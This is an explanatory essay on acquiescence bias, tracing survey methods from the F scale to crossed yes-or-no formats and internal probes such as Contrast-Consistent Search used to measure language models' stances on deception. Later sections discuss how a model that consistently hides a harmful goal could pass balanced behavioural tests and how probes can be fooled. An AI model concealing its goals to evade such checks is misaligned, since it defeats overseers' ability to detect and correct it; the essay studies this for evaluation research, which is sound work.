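In the mid-1950s, Bernard Bass wrote statements opposite to those in the F scale and measured how often people agreed with both a statement and its opposite. According to *The Authoritarian Personality I*, he concluded that about three quarters of the scale's reliable variance (the differences between people that are not random error) came from acquiescence and one quarter from authoritarianism. Jordan's later reanalysis attributes much less to acquiescence, about 22%, and 36% to authoritarian content. The remaining 42% can't be assigned to either, because the more authoritarian respondents also tended to be more acquiescent.

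The estimates also depended on how researchers wrote the reversed items. F-scale items are dogmatic in tone as well as authoritarian in content. Richard Christie and colleagues reversed the meaning and made the tone more cautious. Douglas Jackson and colleagues reversed only the meaning, and found that people who agreed with the original items tended to agree with the reversed ones too. In their data, acquiescence accounted for 43% of the variance in the original scale and content for 19%.

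Jordan explains the discrepancy by a third influence, a liking for sweeping statements. If the reversed item is cautious, this liking makes people less likely to agree with it and is counted as part of the attitude. If the reversed item is as sweeping as the original, the liking makes people more likely to agree with both and is counted as acquiescence. So "acquiescence" in these studies includes any influence that the reversed wording failed to reverse.

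### Rorer's attack on response styles

In 1960, Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston tried to measure the habit of agreeing separately from people's attitudes. They measured each person's overall agreement across 360 items on very different subjects, so that attitudes would largely average out. They called those who agreed most yeasayers and those who agreed least naysayers.

Around the same time, Jackson and Samuel Messick argued that acquiescence was one of two response styles dominating the MMPI, a personality questionnaire used in psychiatric diagnosis. As part of their evidence, they showed that on many scales, the items scored for a "true" answer correlated weakly or even negatively with the items scored for a "false" answer, though both sets should measure the same trait.

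Leonard Rorer replied in 1965 that response styles were a myth. He had people answer both the original MMPI items and reversed versions. On the hysteria scale, the true-keyed and false-keyed halves correlated at only 0.01 among men. But the true-keyed half correlated at 0.66 with its own reversed version, and the false-keyed half at 0.54, with all items scored for content. People had therefore answered fairly consistently, and the two halves were nearly uncorrelated mostly because their items covered different things.

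The error could be very large. Jackson and Messick's analysis implied that acquiescence produced 64% of the variance in the MMPI's R scale. Results from Rorer's reversed items implied 5% for acquiescence and 69% for content. Jackson and Messick objected that Rorer had compared groups retested after different intervals, which would make acquiescence look smaller. Jordan accepts the objection but doubts that it could account for such a large difference.

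Rorer's case was weaker for the F scale. It relied on the finding that different measures of acquiescence don't correlate with one another, but later work with balanced scales found that people's tendency to agree was reasonably consistent. *Direction-of-wording effects in the relationships between scales* (Campbell, Siegman and Rees, 1967) avoided the argument about reversed items by studying how wording affects the correlations between different scales. It found a strong effect for the F scale, even if one rejects every reversed version of that scale. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* concludes that acquiescence is a major factor in authoritarianism scales but not in the MMPI, partly because authoritarianism scales use ambiguous items and score them all in one direction.

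Acquiescence therefore has to be measured by deliberately reversing the questions at issue. Jackson and Messick instead compared different questions on which agreement happened to be scored in opposite directions, and that can lead researchers to mistake a difference in content for a habit of agreeing.

### The algebra of balanced keying

Suppose someone rates $n$ statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The basic model of the answer to statement $i$ is

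$$y_i = k_i\,s + c + e_i.$$

Here $s$ is the person's attitude, $c$ is acquiescence and $e_i$ is random error. The key $k_i$ is +1 if agreeing expresses the attitude and −1 if disagreeing does. With equal numbers of each, the keys add up to zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i = c + \text{error}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k_i\,y_i = s + \text{error}.$$

The plain average of the answers isolates acquiescence. To isolate the attitude, researchers use the keyed average, which is half the difference between the average answers to the two kinds of statement.

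Suppose two people each rate two statements in favour of strict obedience and two against it. The first person answers +3 and +2 to the statements in favour, and +1 and 0 to those against. The second answers +1 and +2 to the statements in favour, and +2 and +3 to those against.

| | Average in favour | Average against | Acquiescence | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | +2.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
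| Second person | +1.5 | +2.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 |

A questionnaire with only the statements in favour of authoritarianism would class both people as authoritarian. The balanced version shows that the second person leans slightly against it.

Let $\kappa$ be the average of the keys, which is nonzero when they don't balance. Ignoring error, the plain average is $c + \kappa s$ and the keyed average is $s + \kappa c$. On the F scale $\kappa$ was 1, so both averages were $s + c$. More respondents or more items keyed the same way could not have separated $s$ from $c$.

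Even in a balanced survey, random error shrinks only as the number of statements grows. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the estimate of a person's attitude from $n$ statements has a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.06 points with two statements and 0.25 with 36. One question about deception and one about honesty would therefore be too few to judge a model reliably, even if they were perfect opposites.

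### Two kinds of acquiescence

The single term $c$ can include two habits. *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (Messick, 1966) distinguishes a tendency to agree with items one doesn't know how to answer from a tendency to accept many different characteristics as true of oneself. Someone with the first tendency would say "true" to both "I am happy" and "I am not happy". Someone with the second would say "true" to "I am happy" and "I am sad", but "false" to "I am not happy", because that statement denies a characteristic.

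Four statements are enough to separate the two tendencies from the attitude. Let $g$ be the tendency to agree and $h$ the tendency to accept characteristics:

| Statement | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| I am happy | $s + g + h$ |
| I am sad | $-s + g + h$ |
| I am not sad | $s + g - h$ |
| I am not happy | $-s + g - h$ |

The average of all four answers is $g$. The value $h$ is half the difference between the averages for affirmative and negated statements, and $s$ is half the difference between the averages for statements expressing happiness and those expressing sadness.

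The table also shows that the result depends on how the item is reversed. A researcher who asks only about "happy" and "not happy" gets a half-difference of $s + h$, which mixes attitude with the habit of accepting characteristics. With "happy" and "sad", the half-difference is $s$ alone. This is a reason to prefer opposites such as "deceive" and "be honest with" over adding a "not", whether or not a layer has processed the "not" yet.

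Jordan tested the distinction on 199 undergraduates, using both kinds of reversal. The tendency to agree was strong, and its variance was about twice as large among students with lower verbal ability. The tendency to accept characteristics was small, so it is a minor concern for human questionnaires of this kind. This result doesn't show how large the tendency is in a model.

### Corrections for many respondents

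When many people answer the same questions, researchers can estimate acquiescence from the pattern of correlations instead of fixing every key at +1 or −1. For person $p$ and statement $i$, the model becomes

$$y_{pi} = \mu_i + \lambda_i\,s_p + c_p + e_{pi}.$$

Here, $\mu_i$ is the average answer to the statement, and the loading $\lambda_i$ describes how strongly and in which direction the statement reflects the attitude. Acquiescence has no multiplier, so a person's habit of agreeing shifts all their answers by the same amount.

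In this kind of model, acquiescence is called a style factor. Billiet and McClendon (2000), in *Modeling Acquiescence in Measurement Models for Two Balanced Sets of Items*, look for a style factor that affects answers about at least two independent concepts, each with its own balanced items. If the same people tend to agree with statements on both sides of immigration and on both sides of trust in government, a habit of agreeing is a good explanation. If they do so only on immigration, they may have mixed feelings about it.

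Albert Maydeu-Olivares and Donna Coffman proposed the random-intercept model in 2006. In this model, $c_p$ is a personal baseline shared by all of someone's answers. The model works with a single set of items, but in its usual form it assumes that the baseline is unrelated to the attitude. Jordan's F-scale estimates cast doubt on that assumption, because the correlation between authoritarian content and acquiescence ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 across six studies. The model also can't distinguish acquiescence from anything else that raises or lowers all of a person's answers, such as a habit of choosing the right-hand side of the scale.

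Centring is a simpler method that subtracts each person's average answer from each of their answers. With balanced items, the average is mostly acquiescence, so what remains is mostly attitude and error. With unbalanced items, centring removes some of the attitude too. If four out of five statements have a key of +1, the average is $0.6s + c$. After centring, a statement with a key of +1 retains only $0.4s$, while the one with the opposite key has $-1.6s$. Centring also forces each person's answers to add up to zero, which creates negative correlations that weren't in the original data. *Recovering Substantive Factor Loadings in the Presence of Acquiescence Bias* compares centring with an equal-loading style factor and notes that the two methods rest on different assumptions.

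A study of one language model effectively has one respondent, so simple averages over questions are more useful than statistical models of how people differ.

### Conspiracy beliefs

Many surveys measure a single belief, such as whether a politician was born abroad, and can't average the answers to 20 items about it. Hill and Roberts addressed this problem in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*. They asked 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China, randomly giving each person either the original statement or one with the opposite meaning. For example, some people judged "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and others "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". Without acquiescence, the share agreeing with the first should equal the share disagreeing with the second.

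On all but one of the 53 questions, the original version produced the higher estimate. Some of the differences were large:

| Belief | Estimate from the original | Estimate from the reversed version |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director alerted Congress to new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% |
| Trump refused to say in the third debate whether he would concede | 53% | 32% |
| Candidates should accept the result even if they narrowly lose | 80% | 52% |
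| People sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly | 24% | 12% |

Among the rumours and conspiracy theories, the largest gap was 43 percentage points, when respondents in China were asked about the claim that Barack Obama was born abroad. Paying people for correct answers to factual questions did not remove the bias.

*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) repeated one of the experiments. The average gap had been 14.7 points in the first study. In the repeat, it was 11.7 points on the original survey platform and 4.9 on a higher-quality panel. Much of the apparent acquiescence therefore seems to have come from careless or fraudulent respondents.

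They also found that the survey company had recorded the education level of 14 people as −3105, a coding error that made acquiescence look more common among the less educated. With the error corrected, it appeared more common among the highly educated, as Hill and Roberts acknowledged in a 2025 correction. On the better panel, acquiescence was unrelated to education. The main result held, but the size of the bias clearly depends on who is answering.

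### Why rare beliefs suffer most

A small habit of agreeing does the most damage when few people hold the belief in question. Suppose a share $b$ of people hold it, and a share $g$ agree with any statement, whatever they believe. If the two are unrelated, the share who agree with the original statement is

$$P = b(1-g) + g.$$

Suppose 2% of people hold a belief ($b$) and 10% of the rest agree with it regardless ($g$). Then 11.8% agree, almost six times the true share, and only about 17% of those who agree hold the belief. If 60% of people held it and $g$ stayed the same, 64% would agree, and about 94% of them would hold the belief. Similarly, if 2% of models have a harmful goal and 10% lean towards "yes" regardless, most of the models that lean towards "yes" do not have the goal.

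The reversed statement is much more accurate for a rare belief. The share who disagree with it, and so seem to hold the belief, is

$$R = b(1-g),$$

or 1.8% in this example. Nearly everyone agrees with the reversed statement anyway, so a habit of agreeing has little left to change.

Hill and Roberts estimate the true share by averaging $P$ and $R$, which assumes that acquiescence raises one by as much as it lowers the other. They call this assumption untested and advise researchers to report both versions separately. If the bias comes from people who agree with everything, the assumption fails for rare beliefs. The average in the example is 6.8%, more than three times the true share, because it counts half of the people who always agree as believers.

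Under this alternative model, the gap $P - R$ equals $g$, so the true share is

$$b = \frac{R}{1-(P-R)}.$$

For the statement about violence, averaging gives 18% and this formula gives 14%. For the FBI statement, the figures are 43% and 38%. The difference is modest here, but it would matter for a belief held by one person in 50.

Reversing a statement doesn't reveal the error caused by random answers. If 10% of people answer at random and the rest answer accurately, 6.8% will appear to hold a belief that only 2% hold, whichever version they see. Cruz and colleagues therefore recommend screening out inattentive respondents as well as using both versions.

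### Faults of reversed items

Respondents sometimes overlook a "not", and the effect depends on how popular the belief is. If 90% of people hold a belief and 10% of respondents miss the "not" in a reversed statement about it, most of those who misread it will agree by mistake. The estimated share of believers will then be 82%, lower than the 90% the original statement would give, which looks like acquiescence. But if only 2% hold the belief, most of the careless readers will disagree by mistake and be counted as believers, raising the estimate to 11.6%. Using statements about both popular and unpopular beliefs can therefore help distinguish misreading from acquiescence, because acquiescence should increase agreement with both.

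Rewriting a statement without "not" avoids this problem but often fails to produce a true opposite. Cruz and colleagues asked some people whether a city manager in Ohio had "confirmed" receiving credible reports of pets being eaten, and others whether the manager had "denied" it. Someone who thinks the manager made no comment should reject both. The statements about violence aren't exact opposites either, because the original said people "sometimes" need to be violent and the reversed version left that word out. A person who thinks violence is usually unnecessary but occasionally justified could reasonably agree with both.

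Imperfect opposites don't seem to explain most of Hill and Roberts's result. The bias was slightly larger on average for the 35 questions whose two versions were clearly logical opposites than for the rest. But someone who agrees with both versions isn't necessarily acquiescing. The psychologist Milton Rokeach suggested that some people have only a weak need for logical consistency, and *Double agreement with reversed items* (1970) leaves that explanation for further study.

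Using equal numbers of items on each side also doesn't guarantee that both sides influence the total score equally. Hare and Peabody point out that answers to authoritarian items vary more between people than answers to their opposites, and so carry more weight in the total. If a habit of agreeing adds 1 point to the answers on one side but 0.6 on the other, half the difference between the two sides is $s + 0.2$, not $s$.

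Even perfect balance corrects only the total score. Each answer still contains $s + c$ or $-s + c$, so a researcher can't treat a single "yes" from a balanced questionnaire as free of bias. The total can also mislead, because someone who strongly agrees with everything scores zero for attitude, the same as someone with no opinion. Reporting the estimate of acquiescence beside the attitude score distinguishes these two people, but it doesn't recover the first person's attitude.

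### Questions without an "agree" option

Researchers can also avoid asking for agreement. A forced-choice question presents two opposing claims, such as "Obama was born in the United States" and "Obama was born abroad", and asks which is more likely to be true. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, uses this format to measure belief in misinformation, then asks people how confident they are. Cruz and colleagues think this format is better in most cases. Hill and Roberts tested a similar multiple-choice format and found no evidence that it was better than their correction, but they had no independent measure of people's beliefs to check either method against.

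With an item-specific question, researchers ask directly about what they want to measure, such as "How good is your health?", and offer answers from "very bad" to "excellent". In the agree-disagree format, people say whether they agree that "My health is excellent". This adds a step, because they must judge their health and then compare it with the statement. "Disagree" is also ambiguous, since someone who chooses it could be in good health or terrible health. Willem Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in 2010 and found that item-specific questions gave better measurements.

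Neither format removes every bias. People may prefer the first claim in a forced-choice question, or one end of an item-specific scale. Researchers deal with the first problem by counterbalancing, which means presenting the options in each order equally often. This differs from balanced keying because swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" changes where "yes" appears but not the attitude it expresses.

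To include order in the basic model, let $o_i$ be +1 when "yes" comes first and −1 when "no" does, and let $r$ be the preference for the first option:

$$y_i = k_i\,s + c + o_i\,r + e_i.$$

If "yes" always comes first, balanced keying still isolates the attitude, $s$, but the estimate of acquiescence becomes $c + r$ because it includes the preference for the first option. If the order is counterbalanced but every key is +1, that preference cancels and the average is $s + c$, as on the F scale. Separating all three requires four versions of each question, with both orders for each key.

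Question order also matters, because the first question on a subject can bring to mind evidence for what it proposes and so influence later answers. For example, someone may recall parties if first asked whether they are outgoing, but silences if first asked whether they are shy. Balanced keying doesn't cancel this effect, because the effect shifts the attitude score itself. Researchers can vary which version comes first or, with a language model, ask each question in a new conversation.

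## How crossed question formats split a language model's yes or no

A researcher can ask a language model hundreds of versions of the same question, far more than a survey could ask one person, each in a new conversation, and see which features of the wording change the answer. Huang did this on a large scale with moral dilemmas. The method splits a model's "yes" or "no" into several terms, most of which correspond to one of the competing explanations of an early "yes".

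### "No" to a question and to its reverse

Huang started from a puzzling result in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of language models. Unlike people, most of the models leaned towards "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice.

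404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The question can be worded as "Do you leave the meeting to help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", and answering "no" to both is contradictory. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

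The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did, but this can't explain the double "no". A model that favoured inaction would answer "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying. Its answer would reverse with the question, as it would if the model were taking a stance.

Cheung and colleagues think the bias towards "no" probably comes from chat training. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had the bias, while the version without fine-tuning did not. Bhatt and Ivanova, by contrast, found that instruction-tuned models had less yes-no bias than their base versions. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of only one model family, and on moral questions, so the effect of chat training may well depend on the model and the topic.

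Reversing the question shows this bias but not its cause. The model would answer "no" to both questions whether it was biased towards the word "no", the last option printed or rejecting the proposal.

Asking the same question more often doesn't help either. When Huang had models rate the dilemmas on numerical scales, random variation between repeated answers accounted for only about 10% of the variance across formats in the median configuration, and the formats accounted for the rest.

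### Reversing the question and the order of the answers

Huang used 19 of Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas word for word and adapted a twentieth. In most of them, the action with the best overall consequences conflicts with a moral rule. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations that differed mainly in how much the model could reason before answering.

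The number of trials makes the evidence look larger than it is. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas, leaving out two about a vet that some models refused to answer. Several of the 18 are variants of one another, so there are only 12 different stories. More trials make the averages for these dilemmas more precise, but they are little help in predicting how the models would answer other dilemmas.

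The basic pair of questions differs in one word: "Do you approve" of the action, or "Do you oppose" it? Let $p_+$ be the share of answers that favour the action when "yes" favours it, and $p_-$ the share that favour it when "no" does. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

The stance $z$ runs from −1, always against the action, to +1, always for it. The bias $b$ is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no".

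Suppose a model says "yes" 10% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes the action. Its stance is 0 and its bias is −0.8. It usually says "no" to both questions, so its answers reveal no preference for or against the action. If a model instead says "no" to the second question only 10% of the time, its stance is −0.8 and its bias is 0, which means it consistently opposes the action. The first question alone can't distinguish these two models, since both say "yes" to it 10% of the time.

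To separate the word from its position, Huang crossed the two questions with the two orders of the answers, "yes or no" and "no or yes". This gives one bias for each order:

$$b_{\text{yes first}} = b_{\text{word}} + b_{\text{position}}, \qquad b_{\text{no first}} = b_{\text{word}} - b_{\text{position}}.$$

Half the sum of the biases in the two orders gives the word term, and half their difference gives the position term. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 in the usual order, meaning it answered "no" about 95% of the time. The word term was −0.70 and the position term was −0.21. Printing "no" first would therefore weaken the bias to about −0.48, but the model would still lean strongly towards "no".

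### Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels

The word term still includes verdict attachment, the tendency to affirm or reject whatever is proposed. Huang isolated it with instructions such as "Answer only with a single letter: A for yes or B for no". Half of the prompts swapped the meanings of the letters. Combined with two questions and two printed orders, this gave eight versions of each dilemma.

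Let $Y$ be +1 if the model affirms what the question proposes and −1 if it rejects it. Let $V$ be +1 for "approve" and −1 for "oppose", and let $G$ be +1 when A means "yes" and −1 when B does. Averages over the eight versions then separate the terms:

$$\text{verdict attachment} = \overline{Y}, \qquad \text{stance} = \overline{VY}, \qquad \text{letter preference} = \overline{GY}.$$

A model that always picked A would affirm in half the versions and reject in the other half, so its verdict attachment would be 0 and its letter preference +1. A model that always affirmed would have a verdict attachment of +1 and a letter preference of 0.

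Huang also used the digits 1 and 2 and the signs + and − as labels. Two models, both with reasoning off, show how different the composition can be:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Bias with "yes or no" | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word term | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position term | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, A and B | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Verdict attachment, 1 and 2 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
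| Verdict attachment, + and − | +0.07 | +0.39 |

Sonnet 4.5 looked strongly disposed to reject things, but most of this disposition disappeared with neutral labels. Its bias followed the labels instead, with a preference of 0.40 for one of the two letters and 0.60 for "I do not" over "I do".

Neutrality doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's answers well. Someone who neither approves nor opposes could reasonably say "no" to both questions, but they would also choose whichever letter meant "no". That would give a strongly negative verdict attachment, and Sonnet 4.5's was close to zero. The figures for this model are less reliable than the others because many of its answers didn't follow the required format. Huang could use only 43% of the planned sets of yes-or-no answers, and the result for A and B covers 11 dilemmas.

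GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased in the ordinary format, but when it answered with letters, it affirmed about 71% of the time, whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed. A balanced test using only "yes" and "no" would not have revealed this bias.

It is unclear why the verdict attachment doesn't appear in the ordinary format. If the influences added up, it would take a preference of about −0.45, toward the word "no", to cancel the attachment. But when Huang used the Chinese words for "yes" and "no" as labels, Luna showed almost no average preference for either word (+0.02) and still had a verdict attachment of +0.36. Having to translate an answer into a label may itself make the model more likely to affirm.

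### Does Luna accept whatever a question proposes?

One would expect a positive verdict attachment, such as +0.42, from a model that accepts proposals and doesn't always go on to reject them. The attachment was positive, between +0.16 and +0.42, for all five sets of labels that Huang crossed in this way and at all three reasoning settings. With the labels A and B, it fell from +0.42 without reasoning to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort, as though more evaluation overturned more of the initial acceptance, while the bias in the ordinary format hardly changed.

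GPT-5.4-mini fits this account less well. Its verdict attachment with A and B rose from +0.22 to +0.32 at low effort before falling to +0.12 at high effort.

A more serious difficulty arose when Huang repeated the experiment with a different kind of reversal. The question pairs, like Cheung and colleagues', asked about opposite courses of action instead of approval and opposition. A general tendency to accept proposals should persist under this change, but Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.13 with letters and signs and +0.07 with digits, none of which could be distinguished from zero. The word term, previously near zero, became −0.29.

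Mixed feelings could explain the difference. In a hard dilemma, someone can approve of an action in some respects and oppose it in others, so answering "yes" to both questions isn't necessarily a contradiction. It is much harder to justify both leaving the meeting and staying in it. Huang did not test this explanation, but it fits the results at least as well as a general tendency to accept. "Do you want to deceive people?" and "Do you want to be honest with people?" fall between these two cases, since a model could want to be honest in general but to deceive in special cases.

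The choice of labels also affects the result. Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning had a verdict attachment of +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with digits, but −0.10 with plus and minus signs, which carry some meaning of their own. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". A researcher who used only one set of labels could mistake an effect of the labels for a tendency to affirm.

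The first version of Huang's paper attributed the bias to answer order and wording, and reported a verdict attachment of about zero in every frontier model tested. The later version includes newer models, some of which have the largest attachments.

### Measuring the stance without a yes-or-no answer

If crossing the formats really isolates a model's stance, a method that avoids "yes" and "no" should find the same stance. Huang asked models how morally acceptable each course of action was, on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. With the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the stance is

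$$\theta = \text{rating of the action} - \text{rating of the alternative}.$$

If a model rates an action 3 out of 10 and the alternative 8 out of 10, $\theta$ is −0.5. Huang averaged $\theta$ over three wordings and both directions of each scale, so 10 meant "totally acceptable" in half the questions and "totally unacceptable" in the other half.

On a scale from −1 to +1, the rating $\theta$ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across formats, depending on the configuration, while ratings for different dilemmas spread over most of the scale. So even models with a large yes-no bias had a reasonably stable moral ranking of the options.

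Huang also asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, and had other language models classify the replies. Of these replies, 97.5% committed to one course of action. The resulting stances correlated at about 0.87 with both the ratings and the stances from the crossed yes-or-no questions. Balancing the formats therefore recovers much the same stance on moral dilemmas as removing "yes" and "no" altogether.

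### Why a small bias can hide a strong pull

A format can change an answer easily when a model is undecided, but hardly at all when its stance is extreme. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Earlier, $m$ and $s$ stood for margin and stance. In this formula, $m$ is instead susceptibility, the amount by which a format shifts the effective stance, and $s$ describes decisiveness. The smaller $s$ is, the more abruptly the answer switches from "no" to "yes" as the stance changes.

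With a susceptibility of −0.4 and an $s$ of 0.3, a dilemma on which the model is evenly divided ($\theta = 0$) gives a $p_+$ of 0.21 and a $p_-$ of 0.79, so the bias is −0.58. If the model is completely opposed ($\theta = -1$), the shares are 0.01 and 0.12, and the bias is only −0.11. The pull is the same in both cases, but when the model is completely opposed, the pull has almost no room to affect the answers.

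A model can show a bias near zero either because the answer words barely affect it or because its firm opinions hide their effect. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where a pull towards either word would have been easy to see. Its estimated susceptibility to the answer words was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. Gemini 3 Flash, which also had a small bias, was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. According to the fitted curves, it had a strong pull towards "no" and a weaker one towards the first option, both mostly hidden by its firm opinions.

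Chat models usually reject deception firmly, so a small bias in their final answers about it would reveal little about their defaults. The yes-no margin, which is the log odds of "yes", avoids this problem if the logistic model is right. The margin is $(\theta + m)/s$ for the "approve" question and $(-\theta + m)/s$ for the "oppose" question. Half the sum is $m/s$, the pull toward "yes", and half the difference is $\theta/s$, however extreme the stance is. Researchers who can read a model's scores can therefore measure a pull that sampled answers would not show.

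Huang tested the curve's predictions on ten new dilemmas, five of them about AI, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The curve predicted an average word term of −0.44 and an average position term of −0.37, and the observed averages were −0.49 and −0.32. The averages were close, but predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word term and 0.39 for the position term. For the position term, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have worked better than the curve. The curve helps explain why biases shrink at the extremes, but it doesn't reliably predict the biases on any single question.

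### What the terms imply for an early "yes"

A default for the word "yes" should appear as a positive word term. There is little sign of a strong default in final answers. The largest positive term in the 23 configurations was +0.18, in GPT-5.4-mini at low reasoning effort, and most of the large word terms were negative.

If models accept a proposal before evaluating it, verdict attachment should be positive. Huang's largest value, +0.42, is more than twice the largest positive word term, so the models' final answers support a pull towards affirming more than a pull towards the word "yes". But Luna's result depends heavily on how the question is reversed, which we wouldn't expect if the model accepted any proposal.

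A model that endorses a harmful goal should take a stance in favour of it. Crossing the question formats tests whether that stance holds across wordings, which is only one part of the definition of endorsement. The dilemmas ask what the model thinks of a choice someone else faces, so its answers don't show that it has a goal of its own or would act on one.

Huang studied only final answers, so nothing in that work corresponds to lens error. Applying the same crossing to each layer would give direct evidence about an early "yes".

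Final answers also can't distinguish an honest model from one that consistently hides a harmful goal. Crossing removes influences that stay the same when the question is reversed, but the effect of deliberate concealment reverses with the question. A model that wanted to deceive people but consistently hid it would say "no" to deception, "yes" to honesty, and rate deception low on every scale. It would show zero bias and a measured stance firmly against deception.

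## What happens when internal probes are given reversed statements

A model that consistently hides a goal can pass every balanced test of its final answers, so some researchers look for its views in its activations instead. In one common method, the researcher supplies both answers, giving the model "Do you want to deceive people? Yes" and then the same question followed by "No", and trains a probe to find which version the model represents as true. The yes-no margin, by contrast, is measured at the position just before the answer.

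In this method, one input always ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", regardless of how the model processes the question. A probe trained to tell the two apart could therefore learn to detect only the answer word. Testing the probe on reversed statements can reveal this problem.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the best-known method of this kind. CCS uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question, so it needs no labels for the right answers.

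Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the answer word. They averaged the activations of all the inputs ending in "Yes" and subtracted that average from each one, then did the same for the inputs ending in "No". A simplified model shows what this achieves. Let $a$ be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", let $t_q$ be +1 if "yes" is the right answer to question $q$ and −1 otherwise, and let $d_q$ be any other two-valued feature of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Suppose the activation is

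$$\phi = \beta_q + a\,u_{\text{word}} + a\,t_q\,u_{\text{truth}} + a\,d_q\,u_{\text{other}},$$

where $\beta_q$ depends only on the question and each $u$ is a direction in activation space. If $t_q$ and $d_q$ are balanced across the questions, centring leaves

$$\tilde\phi = (\beta_q - \bar\beta) + a\,t_q\,u_{\text{truth}} + a\,d_q\,u_{\text{other}}.$$

The average effect of the word is gone, but its interaction with the other feature remains. This interaction has the same form as the truth term because both change sign when "Yes" becomes "No".

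The probe turns each centred activation into a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over all the questions:

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

Here $x^+$ is the question with "Yes" and $x^-$ is the question with "No". The squared difference penalises inconsistency, because the two values should add up to 1. The other term penalises uncertain outputs, which prevents the probe from always returning 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25.

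This loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result, so its accuracy could never fall below 50%. That is harmless on questions with known answers, but on questions about a model's goals, choosing the wrong end would make a rejection of deception look like an endorsement. The same ambiguity affects a newer label-free method that Vicidomini (2026) applied to 14 models in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*.

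Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. This suggested that the method could find correct answers in a model's internal states even when its outputs are wrong.

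### Other features that fit the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't distinguish knowledge from other two-valued features of the questions. For any such feature $h(q)$, coded 0 or 1, a probe that returns $h(q)$ for the "Yes" version and $1 - h(q)$ for the "No" version is perfectly consistent and decisive, so its loss is zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, because the result of training depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

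Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and trained probes on layer 30 of 80. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word every time.

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and the probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer. But in a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new questions about companies, where she had not yet given an opinion, almost half the CCS probes predicted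 the wrong answer she would be expected to give. A probe for harmful goals could likewise detect the view of a character in the prompt rather than the model's endorsement.

Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, but no such labels exist for a model's goals.

### How a "not" can reverse a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on pairs of statements made by adding "not", such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer LLaMA model. The probes had a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for those with one, although only about half of each kind were true. The probe had learned to detect the "not", even though the researchers had centred the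 two groups separately.

Centring protects a linear probe much better than the small non-linear probe that produced these averages. Centring gives both groups the same average activation, so a linear probe's average score, before it is squashed to between 0 and 1, must also be the same for both. A non-linear probe can still use other differences, such as how widely each group is spread.

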